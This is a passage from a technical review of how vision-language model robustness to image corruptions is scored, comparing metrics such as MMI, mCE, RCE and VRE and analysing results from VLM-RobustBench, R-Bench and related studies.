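CIDEr falls furthest in every row, as it did for BLIP, but the metrics now differ on which damage is worse. For BLIP-2, CIDEr falls further under Gaussian noise, while sentence similarity falls further under the adversarial damage. For LLaVA, BLEU-1 falls further under snow than under defocus blur, and the other two metrics show the reverse. CIDEr's agreement with ROUGE-L in the older experiment may therefore reflect how closely related those two metrics are more than the effect of the damage. The study did not collect human ratings of the captions, which could have shown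 which metric was right.

Under Gaussian noise, the average length of BLIP-2's captions relative to the references rose only from 0.98 to 0.99, so a change in length is unlikely to have caused the 71% fall. The study's ranking of noise types is less well supported. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli single out JPEG compression and motion blur as especially harmful, but their table has no results for JPEG and shows the lowest similarity score for defocus blur.

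### Why a caption score can stay flat

Four explanations could account for the small changes in R-Bench's caption scores, and more than one may apply. Each can be checked.

| Possible cause | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Captions retreat to safe, general wording | Objects, colours and relations mentioned at each severity, with precision and recall reported separately |
| The score is already low for clean images | Share of the correctly described points that disappear after deformation |
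| The judge's scale is too coarse | New scores for the same captions from a longer checklist or from people |
| The photographs differ between severities | Scores for the clean copies in each group |

A score that starts low has fewer points to lose, so relative losses are a fairer comparison. GPT-4o lost 5.6% of its caption score and 9.6% of its multiple-choice score, which is a much narrower gap than the absolute losses of 2.4 and 7.9 points. If its columns are indeed mixed up, the multiple-choice loss is 5.3% and the gap disappears. But low starting scores cannot fully explain the smaller caption losses, because the Robust-R1 version lost 28% on multiple choice and only about 5% on captions.

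Coarse judging could hide part of the remaining loss. Suppose a reference point is "a gray cat", and a model writes "a brown cat" under slight blur and "an animal" under heavy blur. GPT-3.5 could reasonably give both a 1 for a partial match, so the score would not show that the model had stopped identifying the species. *Robust-U1* (June 2026) still uses GPT-3.5-turbo to judge R-Bench captions. Researchers could test whether coarse judging hides this loss by rescoring saved captions with a finer method, such as the checklists that separate coverage from precision.

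Comparing a model's captions with each other would also help. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) measures how consistent the outputs of more than 100 models remain under deformation. Li and colleagues object that a model can get a perfect consistency score by making the same mistake twice. That is a good reason not to measure robustness by consistency, but consistency can still show whether the captions changed when the caption score did not.

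The best evidence on generic wording comes from *VisMoDAI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an interactive tool for examining BLIP-2's captions of deformed COCO images. It splits captions into objects, attributes and relations, much as SPICE does. When the researchers altered the contrast at severity 3, fewer captions mentioned a colour than for the clean images, but CIDEr fell only from 132.5 to 129.0 between severities 2 and 3. For some pictures of food, BLIP-2 stopped describing the food in detail and mentioned the colour of the plate instead, a kind of loss that a general score can easily miss.

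Snow had a different effect. At severity 4, the number of captions that described a relation between objects rose from 3,777 to 3,938, and the error rate for relations rose from 57.9% to 72.4%, so BLIP-2 was not avoiding errors by describing fewer relations. The error rates are high even for clean images because the method compares each caption with one reference at a time, and that reference often omits true statements. The method then uses CLIP to identify the true statements that the reference omits, but CLIP is poor at judging such details, so the increase in the error rate is more informative than its level.

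Some of these errors are also debatable. The largest group of relation errors under snow centred on the phrase "snow fall from ceiling", because BLIP-2 had treated the artificial snow as part of an indoor scene. A person describing the altered picture might mention the snow too, but no reference caption does. Scores partly recovered at severity 5, the heaviest snow.

*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) counts errors directly, comparing descriptions of clean and degraded versions of the same scene by their rates of hallucination, critical omission and misinterpretation. If captions become generic, omissions should rise while hallucinations stay level, but if the model guesses, hallucinations or misinterpretations should rise as well. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) extends the study of captions to the flaws left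 when software fills in missing parts of an image, a kind of damage that the standard benchmarks leave out.

Caption accuracy can fall sharply when the score depends on a specific detail. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, checked whether captions identified the household product in 1,859 photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. GPT-4.1, the best of four models, was right for 98% of the photographs without quality problems but only 75% of those with blur, poor framing, rotation or other faults. Its accuracy fell to 69% for photographs with several faults.

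These are also different photographs, and a blurred picture may happen to show a harder product. But Garg and colleagues used a regression to account for features such as rounded cans and nutrition panels, and all four models were still sensitive to image quality. In their survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, the most common error in product captions was missing information, such as the brand name. "A can of soup on a counter" may match most of a general reference caption without identifying the soup someone is about to open.

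## From task scores to a robustness figure

A test with many deformations produces too many scores to compare easily. Saxena and colleagues have 133 per model on each dataset. Researchers therefore condense such scores into a single figure, and the formula they choose can determine which model looks most robust.

### Relative drop

A loss in percentage points takes no account of where a model started, so Qiu and colleagues divide it by the clean score. If $s_c$ is the clean score and $s_p$ the score on deformed images, their MultiModal Impact score (MMI) is

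$$\mathrm{MMI} = \frac{s_c - s_p}{s_c}$$

The robustness figure is meant to separate robustness from ability. The model that loses a smaller share of its score when the images are damaged counts as more robust, even if another model still scores higher on those images.

The formula assumes that a model that can make out nothing scores zero. On four-option questions it would get about 25% by guessing. A model that falls from 85% to 55% has an MMI of 35%, but only 60 of its 85 points were above chance, and it has lost 30 of them, which is half. Subtracting the chance level $g$ in the denominator corrects this:

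$$\frac{s_c - s_p}{s_c - g}$$

How much the correction matters depends on the task. On true-or-false statements, a model that falls from 85% to chance (50%) has an MMI of only 41%, whereas a caption score can fall almost to zero, which gives an MMI near 100%. Qiu and colleagues use the formula for both kinds of task, so their percentages are not comparable between tasks. They also apply it to FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones. Lower FID is better, so the formula gives a negative loss when the images get worse, unless the researcher reverses the sign.

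The robustness figure also depends on whether the formula uses accuracy or error. Ishmam and colleagues publish the error of six models under 14 deformations at five severities. The table compares two of these models, using averages calculated from those errors.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy, deformed | Share of accuracy lost | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLE | 77.1% | 67.7% | 12% | 41% |
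| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 79.8% | 71.1% | 11% | 43% |

VLE loses a larger share of its accuracy than LLaVA, but LLaVA's errors grow by a larger factor because it made fewer on clean images. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the measure. The paper's average for LLaVA is 72.5%, not the 71.1% given here, because it includes the clean images as a sixth severity level.

### Mean corruption error

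The mean corruption error (mCE) compares a model with a reference model instead of with its own clean score. For each deformation $c$, it adds up the model's error rates $E$ at severities 1 to $n$ and divides by the sum of the reference model's error rates $E^{*}$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{E_{c,1} + E_{c,2} + \dots + E_{c,n}}{E^{*}_{c,1} + E^{*}_{c,2} + \dots + E^{*}_{c,n}}$$

The mCE is the average over all deformations, and 100% means as many errors as the reference.

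Saxena and colleagues calculate mean corruption error (mCE) using the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the reference, which on MMBench is Gemma 3. Qwen3-VL-30B has an mCE of 62.9% there, the best of the nine models. But its error on clean images, 9.3%, is already 63% of Gemma's 14.7%, so its mCE largely repeats the difference in clean scores.

This happens because the formula does not subtract the clean error. If a deformation changes neither model's error, its $\mathrm{CE}_c$ is the ratio of their clean errors. On MMBench, the score drops by no more than one point in about half of the combinations of model and setting. Across the eight models other than Gemma, the correlation between mCE and the ratio of clean errors is 0.96.

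The difference between a model's mCE and its relative error rate on clean images is more informative than the mCE itself. InternVL3.5-8B makes 74% as many errors as Gemma on clean images but has an mCE of 81.2%, so damaging the images increased its errors by a larger factor than Gemma's.

On MMMU-Pro, all the models have an mCE between 85% and 101%. The ratios of clean errors alone run from 84% to 100%, because every model gets most of the questions wrong. The mCE range would therefore be narrow even if damage affected some models a good deal more than others, so it is weak evidence for Saxena and colleagues' suggestion that differences in robustness shrink on hard reasoning tasks.

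Hendrycks and Dietterich, who introduced the mCE, also defined a relative version that subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. This isolates the effect of the damage, but it divides by the reference model's own increase in error, which can be close to zero. Under automatic contrast adjustment, for example, the average drop across Saxena's nine models was 0.0 points. As Ishmam and colleagues point out, both versions also depend on the reference model, so figures from papers that use different reference models are not comparable.

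### Relative corruption error

Models can often guess better than chance, which makes the no-image baseline a better zero point than chance. The relative corruption error of Saxena and colleagues divides the drop $\Delta$ by the visual gain $\mathrm{VG}$, the accuracy that the clean image adds:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{VG}} \times 100\%$$

At an RCE of 100%, the model does no better with the deformed image than with no image. A loss that looks small in percentage points can still produce a high RCE if the image adds little to the score. Averaged over all 133 settings, Gemma 3 lost about 2.8 points on MMBench and 2.6 on MMMU-Pro. The undeformed image raised its score by 44.1 points on MMBench but only 10.8 on MMMU-Pro, so its mean RCE was 6.4% on MMBench and 24.2% on MMMU-Pro.

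The measure becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of 7.1 points and a mean RCE of −6.8%, which would mean that damaging the images helped it. The paper gives the sample as 532 questions, but the printed percentages all fit whole numbers of answers out of 324, which would make the gain 23 answers. A single answer would then move the RCE by more than four percentage points, and the −6.8% would correspond to an average improvement of about one and a half answers.

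Averaging over 133 settings does little to make the mean RCE more reliable, because every setting is compared with the same clean score. If that score is a little low by chance, most deformations will seem to help, as 74.4% did for this model. With two more correct answers on the clean images, the mean RCE would have been +1.7%. Saxena and colleagues take the negative value as confirmation that the model barely uses the images in these questions, but the small visual gain is better evidence of that.

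The team also calls two deformations truly adversarial because their RCE for this model exceeded 100%, meaning the model did worse with the deformed image than with no image. In both cases the model lost 24 answers, one more than the 23 the image had added.

The visual gain also has a sampling error. If 81 answers changed between right and wrong when the researchers removed the images, the standard error of the gain would be about nine answers, so a measured gain of 23 would be compatible with a true gain of anywhere from 5 to 41. A deformation that loses five answers could then have an RCE anywhere from 12% to 100%. Saxena and colleagues note that every visual gain in their study exceeded seven points, so they could always divide by it, but the result was far less precise on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, where the gains were about four times as large on average and the sample was bigger.

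The figures in this section come from the March 2026 version of the study by Saxena and colleagues. A later conference version covers 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini.

### Agreement between clean and deformed outputs

Another approach is to compare a model's output for the deformed image with its output for the clean one. This needs no reference answers, so it is easy to apply to new images. MMCBench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, uses 29 image deformations at two strengths. It tests each model on 1,000 random images and on the 1,000 whose captions changed most in a trial with three older models.

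MMCBench scores captions in two ways. The first uses a text-embedding model to measure the similarity between the captions of the clean and the deformed image. The second uses CLIP to compare the caption of the deformed image with the clean image. MMCBench adds up the similarities for all 29 deformations and multiplies by 100, so the maximum is 2,900. The best model, CogVLM, averaged 857 on the CLIP version, or about 0.30 per deformation. This result is better than it looks, because CLIP similarity rarely exceeds 0.4 even for a correct caption.

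A model that answers "yes" to every question gets a perfect consistency score, however badly the images are damaged. The MMCBench paper acknowledges this weakness, and Li and colleagues reject consistency as a measure of robustness because of it.

Their objection applies to the comparison between captions but not to the CLIP version, on which MMCBench bases its main ranking, because a caption that is wrong in the same way both times still matches the clean image poorly. But the CLIP version includes no caption of the clean image, so a model that writes better captions in general starts with an advantage, whether or not image damage affects it. Refusals also lower the score. MiniGPT-v2 came last, which the paper attributes to its tendency to avoid captioning deformed images. For someone who cannot see the picture, a refusal may be better than a false description.

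### R-Bench's absolute and relative scores

Li and colleagues combine correctness and agreement in R-Bench. Let $y$ be the reference answer, $M(I)$ the model's output for the clean image and $M(I')$ its output for the deformed one, and let $S$ be a similarity score from 0 to 1. Then

$$R_a = S\big(y,\, M(I')\big) \qquad\quad R_r = S\big(y,\, M(I)\big)\cdot S\big(M(I),\, M(I')\big)$$

The absolute score $R_a$ is the ordinary score on distorted images. The relative score $R_r$ gives credit for agreement between the outputs for the clean and distorted images only if the clean output was right. R-Bench ranks models by the average of the two scores. If half of the answers to a set of yes/no questions are "yes", a model that always says "yes" gets 0.5 on both scores. It no longer gets a perfect score, but it still gets full credit for answers that are right by chance.

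On multiple-choice questions, where each comparison is either right or wrong, $R_r$ is the share of questions that the model gets right on both images. The difference $R_a - R_r$ is the share that it gets wrong on the clean image and right on the deformed one. At the lowest severity, where people can barely notice the deformation, this was 12 of 170 questions for GPT-4o and one for Qwen2-VL. R-Bench's separate scores therefore contain information about flips that is lost in its final average.

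For captions, $R_r$ multiplies two numbers well below 1. At low severity, the 20 models average 0.385 on $R_a$ and 0.215 on $R_r$. If captions of the clean images score about as well as captions of the barely damaged ones, the agreement between the two is roughly 0.215/0.385, or 0.56. At high severity, $R_r$ averages 0.194, and dividing that by the same 0.385 gives about 0.50. These are estimates, since they divide one average by another and the photographs differ between severities, but they suggest that most of the disagreement is already present at low severity.

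### Disagreement without damage

Much of that disagreement may have nothing to do with the damage. Captions, like answers, vary between runs. A model can describe the gray cat in one run and the wooden table in the next, and a judge may give the pair a low similarity score even though both captions are correct. As with answer flips, the remedy is to run the model twice on the same clean image and subtract:

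$$D = S\big(M_1(I),\, M_2(I)\big) - S\big(M_1(I),\, M(I')\big)$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two runs. If two captions of the clean photograph have a similarity of 0.60 and a clean and a blurred one have 0.56, the blur accounts for only 0.04. Without this baseline, the loss would appear to be 0.44.

R-Bench repeats each evaluation five times and averages the results. This reduces random variation but does not show how much two outputs for the same clean image differ. MMCBench avoids most of the randomness by having models choose the most probable word at each step wherever possible. Two runs on the same image should then be identical, but an edit too small to see might still change an early word and, with it, the rest of the caption. A barely visible alteration would therefore be a useful second control.

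Agreement between answers also misses changes in the option probabilities beneath them, which is the purpose of the Robustness Alignment Score.

### Worst cases

Averages can hide a rare but serious failure, so Saxena and colleagues report the worst-case drop, which is the largest loss in any of the 133 settings, and the severe-failure rate, which is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B lost only about 1.7 points on average, but its worst-case drop was 29.4 points. It failed severely in five settings, a rate of 3.8%.

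In practice, damage is not spread evenly over 133 settings. If an app resizes every photograph in the one way that a model handles badly, all its users get the worst case. Saxena and colleagues report that the largest drop at low severity was 6.1 points, for Qwen3-VL-30B, and that 88.1% of low-severity deformations lowered the score by at most one point.

The severe-failure rate depends on clean accuracy because the threshold for a severe failure does. For Gemma 3, a drop counts as severe if it exceeds 8.5 points on MMBench but only 3.3 points on MMMU-Pro. The model's severe-failure rate was lower on MMBench (8.3%) than on MMMU-Pro (27.1%), even though its worst-case drop was larger on MMBench (32.1 points, compared with 9.9).

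Sampling noise alone could also push a drop past the 3.3-point threshold. Gemma's flip rates on MMMU-Pro imply that about 24 of the 324 answers changed between right and wrong in an average setting. The standard error of the drop is the square root of that, or about five answers, which is 1.5 points. If every setting truly lowered Gemma's score by its average of 2.6 points, none would be severe, but about a third would still cross the threshold by chance, more than the 27.1% that did. Saxena and colleagues fixed the random seeds and the decoding, which makes the results repeatable, but a different sample of questions could still give a noticeably different rate.

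Noise affects the worst-case drop even more, because taking the maximum favors settings whose errors inflate the drop. If none of the 133 settings had any effect and their errors were independent, a standard error of 1.5 points would still produce a worst-case drop of about four points. The two Molmo2 models' worst-case drops on MMMU-Pro are not much larger, at 5.6 points. Noise of this size cannot explain the drops of 26 to 34 points on MMBench. Researchers could remove the selection effect by finding the worst setting on half of the questions and measuring the drop on the other half.

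The maximum also never falls when researchers add deformations or raise the strongest setting. A model tested on 133 settings will tend to have a worse worst-case figure than one tested on 15, so these figures are comparable only within one benchmark.

### Five components and one unified error

Ishmam and colleagues define robustness as a model's expected accuracy over the deformations it will meet, each weighted by how often it occurs in real life. Their averages, however, weight all 14 deformations equally. Users can instead weight five properties of how errors grow with severity. The table shows these properties for two models under Gaussian noise, calculated from the errors in the supplement. $E_l$ is the error at severity $l$, and level 0 is the clean image.

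| Component | What it measures | ViLT | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Drop | Growth in errors at the mildest severity, $(E_1 - E_0)/E_0$ | 1% | 19% |
| Range of error | Highest error minus lowest, divided by the lowest | 52% | 86% |
| Error rate | Slope of the best-fit line through the errors | 2.9 points per level | 3.2 points per level |
| Average error | Mean error over all levels, including the clean one | 33.6% | 28.2% |
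| Average difference | Mean of $E_l - E_0$ over the five severities | 5.9 points | 9.5 points |

To combine these, the team rescales each component so that its lowest value for any pair of model and deformation becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. It then averages over the deformations and takes a weighted sum, the Visual Robustness Error (VRE):

$$\mathrm{VRE}_v = \sum_{\mathcal{M}} W_{\mathcal{M}}\,\mathcal{M}_v, \qquad \sum_{\mathcal{M}} W_{\mathcal{M}} = 1$$

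Here $\mathcal{M}_v$ is model $v$'s value for a component, and $W_{\mathcal{M}}$ is that component's weight. Lower is better, and each weight is 0.2 by default.

With equal weights, ViLT ranks as the most robust of the six models, at 0.230, while LLaVA-1.5-13B has 0.290. But LLaVA makes fewer errors than ViLT on the clean images and in all 70 deformed settings, so it would give more correct answers on blurred or noisy photographs.

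This result comes from weighting the five components equally. Only average error measures how often a model is wrong. The other four measure how much its errors increase, and together they get 80% of the weight. When Ishmam and colleagues gave average error a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, LLaVA-1.5-13B came first. Recalculating the VRE from the published figures shows that ViLT already loses its lead to LLaVA-1.5-7B when average error has a weight of about 0.31.

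Users set the weights through preference scores, which a softmax function converts into numbers that add up to 1. A preference of 1 for average error and 0 for everything else gives average error a weight of 0.40, which is enough to change which system ranks first. Ishmam and colleagues suggest giving more weight to First-Drop and average error if a system will meet only slight changes in weather or light, and to the range and the slope if images will get steadily worse. This is sensible, but users have to choose the weights before seeing the ranking, because otherwise they can pick weights that support almost any system they prefer.

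The components also overlap. PNP, a model that answers by first generating captions, has an error of 35.2% on clean images and between 57.0% and 60.3% at severity 1 of every deformation. Its error then grows slowly. Under Gaussian noise, it rises from 57.5% at severity 1 to 61.6% at severity 5. The initial jump raises all five components, including the slope, so it is counted five times in the VRE.

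The mildest change in brightness lowered PNP's score by almost 22 points and the other five models' scores by at most one. This suggests that PNP's clean score came from a different setup, in which case the drop is little evidence of damage.

PNP affects the other models' scores because its extreme values set the top of the scale for three components. Without PNP, ViLT's VRE would rise from 0.230 to about 0.29, and its lead over LLaVA-1.5-7B would shrink from 0.028 to about 0.01. The paper also gives two VRE values for ViLT, 0.230 and 0.221, perhaps because each was calculated over a different set of models.

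### Choosing a figure

The table sets out what a reader can learn from each figure and what a researcher needs to report with it.

| Figure | Reveals | Hides | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal Impact score | Share of the clean score that a model loses | The part of the score that comes from guessing | The clean score and the chance level |
| Mean corruption error | Errors on deformed images compared with those of another model | How much of the difference already existed on clean images | A shared reference model and the ratio of clean errors |
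| Relative corruption error | Share of the image's contribution that damage removes | Uncertainty in the visual gain, especially when it is small | A no-image baseline and enough questions to measure it precisely |
| Agreement between clean and deformed outputs | Whether the output changes | Whether either output is correct | A comparison of two runs on clean images |
| R-Bench's absolute score | How good the output is on deformed images | Whether the damage caused the errors | Reference answers and the score on the clean copies |
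| R-Bench's relative score | Correct outputs that survive the damage | Answers that the model corrects on the deformed image | Reference answers, paired images and a comparison of two clean runs |
| Worst-case drop | The most harmful setting in the test | How common that setting is in practice | Many questions, and separate ones for finding and measuring the worst setting |
| Severe-failure rate | How many settings cause a large loss | How far each loss is from the threshold | The threshold in points and the sampling error |
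| Visual Robustness Error | A ranking for one chosen set of priorities | Which component decides the ranking | Weights fixed in advance, the five components and the full list of models |

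## Which deformations do the most damage, and whether severity predicts it

An average over many deformations combines losses of very different sizes. In VLM-RobustBench, enlarging the images sixfold lowered models' scores by 31 points on one dataset, while automatic contrast adjustment did not lower them at all. The most damaging deformations also differ between benchmarks, and a stronger setting does not always lower the score further.

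### VLM-RobustBench, deformation by deformation

The benchmark has 133 settings: 42 of its 49 deformations come in three strengths, and the other seven have one setting each. Its questions are a 20% sample of each dataset, balanced by category, with 869 from MMBench and, according to the paper, 532 from MMMU-Pro.

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Saxena and colleagues test 11 open models from four families. Their averages exclude two versions of Qwen3-VL because these reason at length before answering. The version presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models and gives the same headline figures, a loss of about 8 points for mild glass blur and up to 34 for the worst deformations. All other figures here come from the March version.

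The table shows the nine models' average losses in percentage points. The averages for upsampling, elastic warping, zoom blur and strong glass blur are calculated from the results for individual models and families.

| Deformation | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, high (sixfold enlargement) | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic warping, high | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Zoom blur, high | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
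| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Glass blur, high | 5.7 | – |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Darkening to a tenth of the brightness | 1.6 | – |
| Automatic contrast adjustment | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Upsampling lowered MMBench scores the most for every model, by between 26.3 points (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 33.9 (Molmo2-8B). Elastic warping, which stretches small regions of the picture in different directions, lowered them by at most 28.8. Part of the loss from flips and inverted colours may occur because they can change the right answer.

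The figure for darkening is uncertain. The paper also gives an average loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen3-VL models, but only about 3.1% of their answers went from right to wrong, so their accuracy cannot have fallen by 4.0 points. Either figure is well below the loss from mild glass blur, which is harder to notice than darkening.

Some weaknesses are specific to a model family. The strongest shot noise, which resembles the grain in low-light photographs, lowered scores by 12.9 points for Gemma 3 and 12.4 for InternVL3.5, but by 5.6 for Molmo2 and 5.1 for Qwen3-VL. Longer reasoning did not make the models more robust. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B lost 2.5 and 3.8 points on average, while the ordinary versions barely changed. The reasoning versions also scored 12 and 15 points higher on clean images, so their scores had more room to drop.

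### Why would enlarging an image do harm?

Shrinking images to 15% of their size lowered the models' MMBench scores by only about 7.4 points, a quarter of the loss from enlarging them sixfold, even though shrinking discards detail and enlarging only adds pixels.

The paper's list of settings gives the scale factors (1.5, 3 and 6) but not what happens to the enlarged image. If the software crops it back to its original size, the model receives only the middle 44%, 11% or 3% of the scene. That would fit the average losses of about 3, 16 and 31 points, but the test would then measure the effect of missing content, not sensitivity to resampling. The losses might instead occur because very large images exceed a limit in the models' software. Until the procedure is clear, the 34-point loss is weak evidence that ordinary resizing is dangerous.

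### The patch hypothesis

Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest this is because glass blur, warping and resampling rearrange the pixels within the patches that most encoders process, so a patch's features may no longer match the patterns the encoder has learned. Darkening and compression mostly leave the local layout intact.

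In support, the paper reports that spatial and resampling deformations account for 38 of the 58 cases (65.5%) in which a model lost more than ten points on MMBench. But in the results for individual models, at least 37 of these 38 cases come from upsampling, elastic warping, zoom blur and pixelation. Rotation, shear, perspective and affine changes are in the same group and also move the contents of the patches, yet they account for one case at most. Inverting the colours and the strongest solarisation, which inverts only the brighter pixels, both leave every edge in place, but each lowers the score by ten points.

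Qiu and colleagues also applied their deformations to several image classifiers, and the results are further evidence that patches do not make a model especially vulnerable. DeiT, which uses patches, was right 81% of the time when the brightness changed and 59% under glass blur. DenseNet, an older design without patches, dropped further between the same two deformations, from 72% to 41%.

A simpler explanation is that models do badly on pictures unlike those they were trained on, whatever the design of the encoder. Researchers could test the two explanations by training the same model on glass-blurred and warped images. If most of the drop in performance disappeared, patches would not be the main cause. They could also swap the encoder for one without patches and keep the rest of the model and its training the same.

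Either test should measure the encoder's features as well as the final answers. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compared several stages of vision-language models under noise, blur and snow, and found that the responses looked more robust than the earlier stages, apparently because much of the visual information did not reach them even with clean images. A model could therefore give stable answers even if its patch features were damaged.

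### Does harm rise with severity?

Saxena and colleagues check whether each model's loss grows from low to mid to high severity. They count a violation if

$$\Delta_{\text{low}} > \Delta_{\text{mid}} \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta_{\text{mid}} > \Delta_{\text{high}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop in accuracy. Nine models and 42 deformations give 378 sequences. The order failed in 30.2% of them on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The average rank correlation between severity and loss was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

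The paper says that these violations reflect true model behaviour because the deformations and random seeds are fixed, but the results still depend on which questions were sampled. On MMBench, 182 of the 378 combinations lost no more than one point even at mid severity. If low and mid severity both have almost no effect, which one looks worse depends on chance, and the order will be wrong about half the time. This alone could account for roughly 90 of the 114 violations. Both the losses and the sample are smaller on MMMU-Pro, so chance has more influence there.

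Averaged over the 42 deformations, the loss on MMBench rises from about 0.7 points at low severity to 1.9 at mid and 4.6 at high. Severity predicts harm reasonably well within most deformations, but poorly across them. For example, mild glass blur does more damage than strong darkening.

Glass blur is the clearest real exception. Its average loss falls as severity rises, from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1 points for Qwen3-VL and from 9.8 to 8.3 to 7.1 for InternVL3.5. Glass blur swaps nearby pixels at random and blurs the result. The list of settings gives the width of the blur (0.5, 0.9 and 1.3) but no distance for the swaps. A blur of 0.5 pixels does little on its own, since the benchmark's mildest Gaussian blur has the same setting and is not among any model's five most harmful deformations at low severity. Most of the damage must therefore come from the swapping. If the swapping is equally strong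 at all three levels, a wider blur would smooth out more of the scrambled pixels and could make the picture easier to recognise. The severity scale would then be reversed, and we could learn little from the result about how models respond to increasing damage.

Other labels are also misleading. The table compares three of the benchmark's "high" settings with the five levels listed by Qiu and colleagues, who follow ImageNet-C.

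| Deformation | "High" in VLM-RobustBench | Levels 1 to 5 in Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| JPEG compression, quality | 20 | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |
| Pixelation, remaining share of the width | 0.2 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 |

High noise and high compression fall between the first and second of the five severity levels, while high pixelation is more severe than the fifth. High JPEG compression lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 0.3 points and InternVL3.5's by 0.6, while high pixelation lowered them by 6.1 and 13.0. These results support the claim that models tolerate moderate compression, but they do not show whether models tolerate severe compression.

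Even the five established levels do not always run from mild to severe. Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, tested LLaVA-1.5 with 19 deformations at five severities. They applied these to the images for 5,000 questions from TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, and 12,578 from GQA, which asks about objects and their relations, and called the results TextVQA-C and GQA-C. The saturation deformation makes colours paler at levels 1 and 2 and more vivid at levels 3 to 5, so its levels do not form a single scale.

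On GQA, accuracy rose when frost went from level 3 to level 4. This may be because the two levels barely differ. In the settings Qiu and colleagues list, both add the same amount of frost (0.7), and only the weight of the photograph underneath changes, from 0.7 to 0.65. On TextVQA, accuracy recovered when snow went from level 4 to level 5. BLIP-2's captions showed the same recovery in *VisMoDAl* (2025), after a low of 0.318 on BLEU-4 at level 4. Since two models recovered at the same point on different images and tasks, level 5 snow is probably easier to see through than level 4 snow.

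Measures of image similarity do not reliably predict how much a deformation harms captioning. Qiu and colleagues calculated two of them, SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, and LPIPS, which is 0 for identical images. At severity 5, glass blur and zoom blur have similar scores, with SSIM of 0.32 and 0.36 and LPIPS of 0.70 and 0.69, respectively. Yet zoom blur cut BLIP's average CIDEr score by two thirds, while glass blur cut it by only 4%.

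### Why benchmarks disagree about glass blur

Qiu and colleagues found that glass blur was among the mildest deformations in captioning, image retrieval and visual reasoning. In VLM-RobustBench, however, it is the most harmful deformation at low severity for eight of the nine models on MMBench. Blur width does not explain the difference, since it ranges from 0.7 to 1.5 in Qiu and colleagues' study and from 0.5 to 1.3 in VLM-RobustBench.

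Image size may explain much of it. In the earlier study, pixels move by one to four positions. Four pixels are 1.8% of the width of a 224-pixel image but 0.6% of the width of a 640-pixel COCO photograph. The older models also shrink photographs before encoding them, which averages neighbouring pixels and hides small swaps. The classifier results fit this explanation. On ImageNet pictures, which researchers usually deform at 224 pixels, glass blur was the third most harmful of 17 deformations for DeiT.

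The results of Usama and colleagues are also consistent with this. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's approximate accuracy at severity 5. Its accuracy on clean images was 57.5% for TextVQA and 62.5% for GQA.

| Deformation | TextVQA | Loss | GQA | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 56% | 1.5 | Just under 50% | 13 |
| Impulse noise | 53% | 4.5 | 50% | 12.5 |
| Elastic warping | 51.6% | 6 | 49.3% | 13 |
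| Low contrast | 51.6% | 6 | 52.7% | 10 |
| Zoom blur | 45% | 12.5 | 51% | 11.5 |
| Pixelation | 45% | 12.5 | 45% | 17.5 |

Glass blur and noise act on individual pixels, so they matter less in a large photograph that the model then shrinks. Zoom blur and pixelation scale with the picture, so shrinking it doesn't remove them. TextVQA's photographs tend to be larger than GQA's, and the deformations that scale with the picture do by far the most harm on TextVQA.

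Newer models accept larger images, so fine damage that older models averaged away can now reach the encoder. The difference between the two benchmarks may therefore reflect resolution more than a decline in robustness. The task could also contribute, because a general caption needs less fine detail than a multiple-choice question about that detail. If the two programs swap pixels over different distances, they also apply different deformations under the same name. A researcher could separate these causes by resizing all images to one size, applying one program, and giving old and new models both tasks.

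Findings on zoom blur are more consistent across studies. Qiu and colleagues found it the most harmful image deformation overall, and so did Chen and colleagues in their comparison of adaptation methods. It ranks third in VLM-RobustBench at high severity on MMBench and first on MMMU-Pro.

### Reading text and recognising objects

Usama and colleagues conclude that blur and snow most impair reading text, while frost and impulse noise most impair reasoning about objects. Their figures support a more limited claim, because zoom blur greatly impairs reading but glass blur barely affects it. The paper's overall analysis contradicts these detailed results by listing glass blur among the worst deformations for TextVQA.

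The paper also describes contrast changes as more harmful on TextVQA than on GQA, but GQA lost more when measured from the clean scores. Part of GQA's loss may be an artefact, because even the mildest contrast, warping and glass blur settings left it at 58–59%, at least 3.5 points below its clean score. The clean score may come from a slightly different setup. Glass blur and noise would still harm GQA's object questions much more than TextVQA's reading questions if those 3.5 points were subtracted from GQA's losses.

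Noise and warping do less harm to reading than to recognising objects, which is surprising because small letters depend on fine detail. Image size is one possible reason. Another is that the prompt may have included text that a separate program had read from the clean photographs, which would let LLaVA-1.5 copy the answer without reading the damaged image.

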